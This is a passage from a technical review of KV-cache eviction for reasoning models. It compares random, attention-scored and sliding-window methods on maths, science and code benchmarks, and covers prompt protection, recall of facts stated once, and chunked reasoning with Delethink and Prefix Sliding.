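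The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B, with both AIME editions pooled.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 93.9 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 46.2 | 80.7 |
| Random Attention | 87.4 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 43.8 | 74.4 |
| TriAttention | 86.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 75.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 46.1 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 70.0 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 37.1 | 71.2 |
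| SnapKV | 70.3 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 39.5 | 50.7 |

The main results cover 60 comparisons between Random Attention and a scored method, across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. Random Attention did significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one, against TriAttention on code with Qwen3-32B. Adding Qwen3-14B brings the totals to 80 comparisons and four significant losses. Wang and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the significant results in either direction may be due to chance.

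TriAttention is the fairest comparison for Random Attention because it also keeps the prompt. Across the four models and five columns of results, the gap between them ranged from 2.9 points in favour of Random Attention to 2.8 points against it, and averaged zero.

Random Attention was less accurate than full attention in all 20 of those combinations, by 1.2 to 8.1 points and about 4 on average. Phi-4-reasoning lost the least, about 2 points, probably in part because it writes shorter traces and so loses less of them on some tasks. With half the budget on MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 78.9%, 15 points below full attention. So at these budgets, choosing tokens at random can replace scoring them, but the discarded reasoning still had some value.

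Random eviction also made the traces longer. Qwen3-4B averaged 7,100 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 5,300 under full attention and 14,200 with SnapKV.

Random Attention has no scoring step, so it can run faster on a busy server, where every request has to wait while the software compresses one request's cache. With 128 requests and outputs of about 32,000 tokens, it generated 32–43% more tokens per second than TriAttention. For outputs of 8,000 tokens, full attention was faster than both, because memory was no longer the limit.

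### When the cache loses the question

Many of Random Attention's wins come from keeping the whole prompt. SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE protect only a few tokens at the start of the prompt and can evict the rest. Wang and colleagues therefore reran every method with the whole prompt protected. They also tested a recent window, which keeps only the latest tokens, and a version of Random Attention without prompt protection. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding prompt protection.

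| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500: without | With | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| Recent window | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

A prompt of about 90 tokens takes up less than a tenth of a 1,024-entry budget, yet protecting it from eviction improved random eviction by 41.5 points and the recent window by 59.7.

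The survival formula explains why accuracy collapses under random eviction. A trace of 5,300 tokens goes through about 65 draws, and 0.94<sup>65</sup> is about 2%, so by the end each head holds about two of the 90 prompt tokens. Random eviction without the rule still solved nearly half the problems, probably because short solutions finish while much of the question is still in the cache, and because reasoning models often restate the problem at the start.

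Methods that had been losing more of the prompt gained more from the rule. SnapKV gained the most and R-KV almost nothing. In Wang and colleagues' logs, an average head held 11–22% of the prompt's tokens under SnapKV, 20–29% under VaSE and 26–67% under R-KV.

Wei and colleagues found that the prompt's influence fades after the first steps and returns later. A method that scores tokens only by recent attention can therefore evict the question before its influence returns.

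When every method kept the prompt, SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE scored within 2.2 points of one another in each of the four settings Wang and colleagues first tested. On Qwen3-4B they were still 4–6 points below Random Attention, which suggests that choosing tokens by their importance scores worked slightly worse than choosing them at random. In a wider set of 27 results where the methods kept the prompt, none was higher than Random Attention's.

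Earlier comparisons in which random eviction or a recent window did badly are therefore hard to interpret. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, random eviction scored about 53% on GSM8K with Qwen3-4B and a budget of 512, compared with 64.3% for SnapKV and 88.4% for full attention. The gap between random eviction and SnapKV may not show that scoring helps, because nothing in the described set-up protects the prompt, so the random baseline probably lost much of the question. The poor StreamingLLM results from Liu and colleagues have the same problem, since StreamingLLM protects only four prompt tokens.

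Question answering over documents provides independent support. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, Garcia (2026) tested seven eviction policies on 162 questions with prompts of up to 1,920 tokens. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. Without protection, no policy with Qwen2.5-3B scored above 0.038, compared with 0.315 for the uncompressed cache. Protecting both ends of the prompt, by reserving a tenth of the cache for each, raised most policies to between 0.25 and 0.29 at a cache size of 256.

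These prompts have the instructions and the question at the ends and the document in between, so a model can lose much of the document and still do fairly well. When the ends were evicted, the model repeated itself. Under one policy, 95.3% of its four-word sequences were repeats when the ends were unprotected, compared with 0.1% when they were protected. Some of the loops in other eviction studies may therefore have occurred because the question was evicted.

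Garcia also found that using attention to choose which tokens to evict helps a little. With a cache of 256, protected random eviction scored 0.250 and the protected attention-based methods scored 0.290. At 128 and 512 the gap was less than 0.01. In a harder test, where the model had to find one fact in 64,000 tokens, keeping the most recently used entries recovered 39.8% of the uncompressed score, while random eviction recovered 14.9% with twice the cache. These models wrote at most 128 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long reasoning, but they show that random eviction works badly when the needed text appears only once in a long input.

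A prompt is such a text, because it usually gives each instruction once. Chen and colleagues compressed only the system prompt, which contained a task and a request to keep the instructions secret. As compression increased, the models continued to do the task but began to reveal the instructions. Several methods had kept more of the text that came last. One method evicted almost evenly from both parts but still did badly, because it kept the wrong words within each. Protecting a hand-picked list of keywords, without increasing the budget, consistently reduced the damage.

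That result suggests a way around the main weakness of keeping the whole prompt, which is the space it takes up. LiveCodeBench prompts average 557 tokens, and the longest fill half of the 3,072-entry budget before the model has written anything. Much of that text describes input formats, and Wang and colleagues suggest a better rule could compress it.

### Why most of the reasoning can go

The prompt is different because the model didn't write it. Wang and colleagues argue that models repeat their own intermediate results often enough for random eviction to leave at least one copy of whatever they still need. The hexagon problem, in which a distilled Llama model derived the same side length four times, fits this.

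The survival formula gives a sense of how much a few copies help. If a model wrote a one-token value several times, and the *j*-th copy has been through *n*<sub>j</sub> draws, the chance that a head still holds at least one copy is

$$p=1-\prod_j\left(1-0.94^{\,n_j}\right)$$

If *H* heads draw independently, the chance that at least one holds a copy is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>H</sup>. The table gives this probability for a layer with eight heads.

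| Times written | Draws since each copy | In a given head | In at least one head | In at least two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 8% | 51% | 14% |
| Twice | 40, 20 | 35% | 97% | 83% |
| Four times | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 75% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A value written 10 draws ago has a 54% chance of being in a given head, regardless of any earlier copies. Restating a value therefore helps mainly by making it recent. This would also explain why a window of recent tokens works so well once it also keeps the prompt.

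Longer values need more copies because every token has to survive. Qwen3 uses one token per digit, so if a four-digit number was written only once, 40 draws ago, there is only about a 7% chance that each digit is still in at least one head. If the model wrote the number again 20 draws ago, the chance rises to 88%.

Based on the logs, the independence assumption seems close to correct. For tokens 1,000–2,000 tokens old, each head has a 19% chance of holding a given token. If the heads were independent, at least one of eight would hold it 81% of the time, and the measured figure was 78%.

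### Whether copies in different heads help

A copy in the cache is useful only if the model can read it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into MATH-500 traces and asking for the value 1,536 tokens later. They kept the fact in some of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads and evicted it from the others. The model has eight such heads per layer, so each one presumably stands for the same-numbered head in every layer. They applied the usual random eviction to the rest of the trace.

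The model gave the right value in 3% of trials when the fact was only in the best single head, and in 1% when it was only in the next best. With the fact in both heads, it succeeded in 60% of trials, far more than the two separate rates combined. It succeeded in 83% with three heads and 99% with all eight.

In another test, the researchers split the fact across heads one token at a time, so that no head held two neighbouring tokens. The model retrieved the value in 33% of trials, compared with 39% when the same amount of memory held the sentence intact. Heads can evidently combine fragments, so the copies don't have to be readable sentences, at least for a short fact in this one model.

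Combining copies across heads mattered little on real problems. Wang and colleagues ran a version in which all heads kept the same randomly chosen tokens, which cut the share of tokens 1,000–2,000 tokens old that survived in at least one head from 78% to 16%. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 87.1% with shared draws and 87.4% with separate draws. At half the budget, the scores were 78.8% and 78.9%.

That comparison shows that variety between heads doesn't protect the reasoning on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues conclude that restatement must protect it, though they acknowledge that they inferred this rather than measured it.

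At least two other explanations are possible. The surviving entries may carry information about evicted neighbours, as the summaries in Kontonis and colleagues' experiment apparently did. The model may also recompute lost values from the question, which would explain why keeping the question matters so much and why traces grew longer. Some of the repetition would then be a result of eviction.

To help separate these explanations, one could count how often models restate values under full attention, delete all but one copy of each, and then evict tokens at random. If accuracy normally holds up because models restate values anyway, it should now fall sharply. If models can redo lost work, the main effect should be longer traces.

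### Whether a score can still prevent loops

Kolawole and Smith found that EpiKV's ranking by recent attention reduces loops. This seems to conflict with the claim that scores add almost nothing, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Random Attention | EpiKV |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 (three sizes), Phi-4-reasoning | Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Budget on MATH-500 | 1,024 per head, with 512 and others in a separate test | 512, 1,024 and 4,096 |
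| Output limit | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Choice of next token | sampled at random | always the most probable |
| Loss against full attention on MATH-500 at 1,024 | 1.2–8.1 points | none measurable for Llama, 3.8 points for Qwen |

The output limit is probably the most important difference. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026), R-KV with the cache cut to a quarter lengthened the average MATH-500 trace from 3,269 tokens to 4,538 on the distilled Qwen-7B and from 4,410 to 7,892 on the distilled Llama-8B. With an average near 7,900, many runs would exceed a limit of 8,192 and count as wrong, while a limit of 32,768 would let most of them finish. Random Attention also lengthens traces, so its accuracy would probably drop more under Kolawole and Smith's limit.

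Always choosing the most probable token can also make loops worse, because once a repeated sentence becomes the most likely continuation, the model keeps repeating it.

The findings may still be compatible. Kolawole and Smith showed that current attention beats a permanent score, but this doesn't imply that it beats using no score at all. Random eviction avoids the build-up of stale tokens that a permanent score allows, because it protects no token permanently. In Wang and colleagues' logs, VaSE keeps a fixed group of old tokens, while random eviction steadily removes old tokens.

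EpiKV also keeps some tokens from every part of the trace, a feature that helped in Kolawole and Smith's tests. Part of EpiKV's advantage over other scores may come from this coverage, which uniform random eviction also provides.

SnapKV with the prompt protected is the closest to a direct test, because its score resembles EpiKV's. On MATH-500 it trailed Random Attention by 4.5 points with Qwen3-4B and by 2.1 with Phi-4-reasoning, so recent attention alone is unlikely to give a large advantage. But SnapKV lacks EpiKV's other parts, and Wang and colleagues report average lengths rather than the number of runs that got stuck. Running random eviction with the prompt protected in Kolawole and Smith's set-up and counting the unfinished runs would resolve most of this uncertainty. The component tests in the later *AvoKV-E* don't help, because they compare versions of one score with each other.

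Some theory also supports evicting partly at random. Geh and Israel (2026), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, treat eviction as estimating what attention would have returned from the full cache. A method that always keeps the top-scoring entries repeats the same error, because it leaves out whatever its score undervalues. Sampling makes the errors vary, and a method can then correct for the missing entries while the model writes. Their method, which makes this correction, was more robust across tasks than existing methods. Random Attention doesn't make it, so the argument supports sampling in general more than Random Attention in particular.

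### Facts stated only once

Wang and colleagues themselves demonstrated a clear weakness of random eviction. They stated a passcode once, let 57 evictions pass (about 3,600 tokens or more), and then asked for it. The table gives the share of traces in which the model reproduced the passcode and the average log probability it gave to the right answer (0 would mean certainty).

| Method | Passcode reproduced | Average log-probability |
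|---|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6% | −0.71 |
| VaSE | 34.4% | −3.88 |
| TriAttention | 1.6% | −11.11 |
| SnapKV | 0.4% | −11.11 |
| Random Attention | 0% | −18.35 |

With a budget of 1,024, a token has about a 3% chance of surviving 57 draws in any one head. Across eight heads, that leaves an average of a quarter of a copy per layer. In the planted-fact experiment, even one full copy in a single head was rarely enough.

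R-KV probably does well at keeping the passcode because it penalises similar keys. A passcode in the middle of a maths solution resembles nothing else in the cache, so it gets a high score. But keeping the passcode didn't make R-KV accurate on reasoning tasks. It had the best eviction result in only one column of the main table, HMMT with Phi-4-reasoning, while TriAttention was the best overall of the methods that score tokens and almost always lost the passcode. If these benchmarks often required a fact stated once long before, R-KV should have had an advantage.

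In *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?*, a different Wang (2026) proves a related result about chains of lookups. The input is a table in which each entry names another entry, and the model must start at the first entry and follow *k* of these links. Each link appears only once. The proof assumes that the model works by doubling, finding where two links lead, then four, then eight, so following 16 links takes four stages.

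If the model can read a random quarter of 100,000 entries at each stage, chosen without regard to the table's contents, its chance of getting through all four stages is at most about 0.5%. If the cache can adapt to the chain, the best possible chance is 25%, however many stages there are. The proof supports the claim that evicting tokens without regard to their content fails when nothing is repeated. It doesn't show that the scores used by real eviction methods can follow a chain, and TriAttention and SnapKV failed even to keep a passcode in the cache.

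Wang also suggests that this gap explains why attention-based eviction beat random or recency-based eviction in earlier reasoning tests. A simpler explanation is that the other methods evicted the prompt, since most of attention-based eviction's advantage disappears when every method keeps the question. The paper's main claim, about how many layers a model needs when its cache is small, is a conjecture.

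Code may be a practical case where facts are stated only once. On LiveCodeBench, TriAttention beat Random Attention by 2.3 points with Qwen3-14B and 2.8 with Qwen3-32B, although both methods keep the prompt. The larger model wrote 18,400 tokens on average with Random Attention, compared with 12,800 with TriAttention. A program often defines a name or an interface once and uses it much later, which would explain the gap, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

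Agent tasks, in which a model looks things up over many steps, may be harder still. *StepKV* (2026) found that accuracy under a compressed cache fell as the number of steps rose, especially with small budgets, which it attributes to later decisions that depend on early evidence. H2O and TOVA quickly discarded the early steps, while a method that scored whole steps as well as tokens kept more of them. Since an agent often reads evidence once and has no reason to write it out again, Random Attention would be a poor choice for these tasks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

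They suggest reserving a few slots in each head for unusual tokens and filling the rest at random, but they haven't tried it. They also haven't measured how often a reasoning model uses a value that it last wrote more than a full budget earlier. If that is rare, a cache that holds only the question and the latest part of the trace should lose very little.

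## Keeping only the question and the most recent tokens

In August 2026, Muennighoff and colleagues tested a cache of this kind on an unmodified reasoning model. Their method, Prefix Sliding, keeps the whole prompt and the latest W tokens of the trace, and evicts the tokens in between from every layer and head. Because the cut-off is sharp, varying W tests fairly directly how far back the model needs to read.

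If the instructions take up 40 tokens, the question takes up 60, and W is 4,096, the cache never holds more than 4,196 tokens, however long the trace gets. With full attention, a trace of 100,000 tokens would require caching about 24 times as many.

In the toy problem ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, each result matters only for the next operation, so a short window is enough. But if the problem ended by adding the first sum again, the model would have to keep 126 in the window, write it again or recompute it.

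### The evidence from attention

Muennighoff and colleagues motivate the method with the attention weights from one AIME 2025 trace by Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over all layers and heads. The first four tokens, which act as sinks, get much of the weight. The rest of the prompt and the marker that opens the trace get more weight than the reasoning in the middle of the trace. The weights then fall until the last few tokens, where they rise sharply.

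This fits the fading milestone tokens that Hu and colleagues described, but one averaged trace is weak evidence. The average can hide a single head that attends to one old result. The plot also shows the weight per token, and small weights add up. For example, if 15,000 middle tokens each got a weight of 0.00002, together they would get 30% of the attention.

### How large the window has to be

Evicting the middle tokens is a better test. The table gives the accuracy (%) and average output length of Qwen3-1.7B without extra training, from 64 runs per question.

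| Window W | AIME 2025 | Tokens | GPQA | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7 | 47,643 | 35.9 | 30,107 | 89.8 | 9,310 |
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 29,943 | 37.0 | 16,707 | 91.5 | 7,069 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 | 19,373 | 38.0 | 13,605 | 91.4 | 6,229 |
| 16,384 | 35.3 | 19,872 | 38.2 | 14,378 | 91.5 | 6,160 |
| Full attention | 34.2 | 19,158 | 37.6 | 11,403 | 91.7 | 6,056 |

With a window of 8,192 tokens, the model was about as accurate as with full attention on all three tests. MATH-500 provides little evidence about windows this large, because most of its traces fit inside them. AIME is more informative, because a typical trace had lost over half its tokens by the end. The model still wrote about as many tokens as under full attention and solved about as many problems. The apparent gain on AIME may be chance, since the scores have a standard error of roughly one point.

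With a window of 4,096 tokens, accuracy stayed within a point of full attention, but the traces were 56% longer on AIME and 47% longer on GPQA. With 2,048 tokens, accuracy on AIME fell by 6.5 points, although the model wrote 2.5 times as much. So the smaller windows removed useful information, and the extra writing only partly made up for the loss.

The extra length could come from the model redoing lost work or from some runs never stopping. If the output limit was 262,144 tokens, as in the team's comparison of methods, another 12% of AIME runs reaching it would explain the whole increase at W = 2,048. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

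### Equal tokens and equal time

The paper's main comparison gives Prefix Sliding and full attention the same thinking time. On 128,000-token sequences, one processor generated 5,224 tokens per second with a 4,096-token window and 448 with full attention. A model with Prefix Sliding can therefore write far more in that time, and it scores higher. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra tokens rather than to better ones.

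Comparing accuracy at equal time is sensible for someone who wants answers quickly, but it reveals little about rereading, because a model could lose useful information through eviction and still score higher by writing several times as much. Studying rereading requires comparing accuracy at an equal number of tokens, and only the rows for 8,192 and 16,384 on AIME and MATH-500 come close to that. Capping both methods at the same length would give a clearer result for the smaller windows.

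Code needs a longer window. On LiveCodeBench, the model matched full attention only with a window of at least 16,384 tokens. After inspecting samples, Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model starts writing a function and then reasons in the comments, sometimes for thousands of tokens. By the time it returns to the code, the function's opening lines may have left the window. This supports the previous section's suggestion that programs depend on text the model writes only once.

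### Restarting from a short piece of text

Muennighoff and colleagues also compared Prefix Sliding with three alternatives on AIME 2025, using a 4,096-token window:

- A plain sliding window keeps the latest tokens but not the prompt. Accuracy stopped improving at long thinking times because the model had lost the question. Wang and colleagues' recent-window test found a similarly large effect from protecting the prompt.
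- The last-*k* method lets the context fill up, then restarts the model from the prompt and the last 256 tokens.
- The summary method restarts the model from the prompt and a summary of up to 256 tokens, which the model writes itself.

The last two reached good accuracy but needed more time than Prefix Sliding, partly because the model has to process the carried text again. The choice of *k* = 256 is also based on a narrow test. With a context of 2,048 tokens and one restart, the model scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at *k* = 256 and 54.6% at *k* = 1,024. But carrying more text leaves less room for new text. The total allowance fell from 3,840 tokens to 3,072, so the lower score doesn't show that the extra context was unhelpful.

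Published failures from both restart methods involve the same problem, about a trapezoid with an inscribed circle. In the last-*k* run, the carried text began in the middle of a formula and contained both side lengths, 12 − 6√3 and 12 + 6√3, but the model derived them again. In the summary run, the summary included both lengths and left only the sum of their squares to compute, but the model started from the beginning. The instructions warned that the summary might be wrong and told the model to check it before using it, so the model may just have been following them.

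Larger carryovers work much better. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, introduced Delethink, which splits the reasoning into chunks:

1. The model writes up to 8,192 tokens.
2. The method clears the context, including the cache.
3. The model receives the question again, followed by the last 4,096 tokens it wrote.
4. The model writes up to 4,096 more tokens, and the cycle repeats.

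Delethink also keeps the first 100 tokens of the trace, in case they contain a plan. The table gives accuracy (%) for three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, none of which had been trained to work this way.

| Model size | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Full context | 29.3 | 23.6 | 33.9 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Delethink | 37.2 | 29.5 | 34.6 | 19.9 |
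| 7 billion | Full context | 54.4 | 40.5 | 50.7 | 37.9 |
| 7 billion | Delethink | 64.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.7 |
| 14 billion | Full context | 68.9 | 52.8 | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| 14 billion | Delethink | 71.8 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The gains don't show that forgetting helps, because the full-context runs were limited to 32,000 tokens, while Delethink can continue far beyond that. Aghajohari and colleagues also suspect that a model in a short context behaves as if it had plenty of room left, so it is slower to stop. The safer conclusion is that these models can continue from recent text alone with little or no loss.

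Models differ in how much recent text they need. When Aghajohari and colleagues used 8,192-token chunks and varied the carryover from about 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, keeping the total allowance roughly constant, the accuracy of the distilled models barely changed. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which writes with a much longer native context, did better with larger carryovers on AIME and LiveCodeBench. With 2,048-token chunks, the distilled models almost never finished within their allowance.

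With Delethink's 16,384-token chunks, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B recovered most of their full-context accuracy and solved nearly the same number of problems as with full context. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, GPT-OSS-120B solved 161 questions with Delethink and 159 without, counting a question as solved if most samples were correct. Both models did worse with 8,192-token chunks.

Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task that would break the method, and chose crosswords because a solver has to remember the words it has already placed, and a large grid may not fit in the carryover. Both large models did about as well as with full context on 7×7 puzzles, but worse on 14×14 puzzles.

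### How information outlives the window

Information can survive in two ways after its original tokens leave the window. The simpler way is for the model to restate it. If the model writes 126 again each time before the last copy leaves the window, it can keep the number indefinitely.

The other way the model can use the older text is through the cache entries of later tokens, which may hold some of that text's content. In practice, this reaches only about 1.5 windows back, as the first section explained.

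An invented example shows why that reach is so short. Suppose each of 36 layers keeps 95% of a token's vector and takes the other 5% from an equally weighted average over the window. On average, the material in the final vector then comes from 0.9 windows back. Less than a tenth of it comes from more than two windows back, and about 0.1% from more than four. Real heads can copy a particular token strongly instead of averaging, so information may sometimes travel further.

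Muennighoff and colleagues have some direct evidence, from an experiment meant to save memory during training. They took traces of up to 16,384 tokens that a model had written with a 2,048-token window. They then recomputed the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens from only the end of the trace, and measured the mismatch with the original probabilities using KL divergence:

- With only the last 2,048 tokens as input, the divergence was above 0.1.
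- With 4,096, it was much lower.
- With 8,192, it was slightly lower again, and about the same as with all 16,384.

With 4,096 tokens, every scored token has its full window, but the oldest entries in that window lack the context they originally had. The small improvement from using 8,192 tokens is therefore a rough measure of how much earlier tokens influence the scored token through the entries in its window. It is an average over tokens, so it could miss a few places where an old result mattered a lot.

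Delethink rules out the second route because it recomputes every entry at each restart. Its success with models not trained to use it suggests that restating results, or working them out again from the question, is enough on many problems.

Entries can carry information further when they stay in the cache. In Kontonis and colleagues' method, the model never evicts its summaries, so later summaries can read the first one directly. The team also trained a four-layer transformer on synthetic data and found traces of a deleted block up to seven blocks later. This leakage stayed constant during training while the model got better at its task, which suggests the leakage comes from the architecture and doesn't have to be learned.

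### Training with limited memory

Training can test whether a model could learn to reason with fewer tokens in view. Aghajohari and colleagues used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 8,192-token chunks, with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total. It matched or beat the same model trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. A full-context model limited to 8,000 tokens scored 5.5% lower. The extra tokens therefore helped, even though the model never saw more than about 8,000 tokens at once.

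Further training with an allowance of 96,000 tokens brought the model to 49% on AIME 2024, with traces averaging 36,000 tokens. Training with 4,096-token chunks worked almost as well as training with 8,192-token chunks. With 2,048-token chunks, the model started far behind and stayed behind, though it still did better than the untrained model.

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained with Prefix Sliding. At nearly equal memory, the Prefix Sliding model earned higher rewards than the full-attention model. But the full-attention model had to stop at 8,192 tokens while the Prefix Sliding model could keep writing, so this comparison again measures the value of longer traces. In a short run with a 7-billion-parameter distilled model and equal trace lengths, the two methods performed about the same.

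Kontonis and colleagues trained models to keep summaries of their own reasoning instead of a window of recent tokens. The table gives accuracy (%) across 11 maths contests, with the peak cache size in gigabytes in brackets. The control model was trained on the same traces without summaries.

| Model | Unmodified | Control | With summaries | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.3 (2.71) | 49.2 (2.82) | 45.1 (1.08) | 49.4 (1.48) |
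| Phi-4-reasoning | 55.1 (3.06) | 51.4 (3.48) | 48.7 (1.25) | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.7 (3.67) | 58.5 (4.51) | 56.2 (1.74) | not tested |

Much of the loss comes from the training data, since the controls fell by about four to five points without losing any memory. Working from summaries lowered scores by another two to four points. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B to the level of its control, still almost five points below the unmodified model.

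The models with summaries solved problems less reliably than the unmodified models, but could still solve nearly all of the same ones. Over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the two sets of solved problems overlapped by 96.4% on average.

During reinforcement learning, which rewarded only accuracy, the model began to write fewer, longer blocks. This kept more of its reasoning in view before each summary, which suggests that the full text has some value. Longer blocks could also have helped by reducing the number of summaries, and so the chances to make a mistake in one. The researchers had to cap blocks at 7,000 tokens to protect the memory savings.

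Olmo-3-7B-Think is built so that 24 of its 32 layers read only the latest 4,096 tokens. It scored 67.9% on AIME 2026, compared with 66.8% for Qwen3-8B, which uses full attention in every layer. Most layers apparently don't need to read further back, but the other eight could be doing all the long-range reading.

### Whether a trained model still shows what the original reread

As with models trained on thinned traces, good accuracy after this training doesn't show what the original model read. Training with limited memory also encourages a model to write down what it will need later.

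With summaries, the change is deliberate. A GPT-5 model wrote the summaries for the training data, and another call to the model graded each one out of ten. Only 28% of first drafts scored at least eight, and two rounds of grading raised the pass rate to 92%. One rejected draft summarized a calculation of the chance that two basketball teams would have three wins each after six games. It named the method but left out the formula for getting from one game to the next, which the revision added. A model trained on these summaries learns to record the kind of information GPT-5 put in them, which may differ from what the original model would have reread. Summarizing also cut the average block from about 1,150 tokens to 194.

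The change is harder to establish for Delethink. Aghajohari and colleagues say that the model learns to write a useful state near the end of each chunk, but they report rewards, accuracy and lengths, not what the model writes there. With 8,192-token chunks, the untrained model did about as well as with full context, so it may have had little to learn. A change in what the model writes is more plausible with 2,048-token chunks, where it started from a low score. Counting how often the models restate results before a chunk boundary, with and without training, would help show whether training changed this.

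Prefix Sliding's training encourages restating results early in a trace less directly than Delethink's does. To save memory, Muennighoff and colleagues update the model using only the last window of each trace. With a 2,048-token window, the first 97,952 tokens of a 100,000-token trace don't contribute to the loss. Delethink's updates cover every chunk, so they can reward a useful restatement anywhere in the trace.

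The untrained models are better evidence about ordinary reasoning, but they can also adapt while they write. With a 4,096-token window, Qwen3-1.7B kept nearly all its accuracy on AIME by writing 56% more. Some of the extra text may have replaced results that it would otherwise have read from further back. A model that matches full attention can therefore do without distant tokens, but it may still read them when they are available.

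One could test whether a model uses its older reasoning by taking traces written under full attention, blocking attention to everything between the question and the latest W tokens, and measuring which next-token predictions change. Repeating this for several values of W would show how often a step reads further back than W tokens. The affected steps could then be checked for results that the model had written only once.
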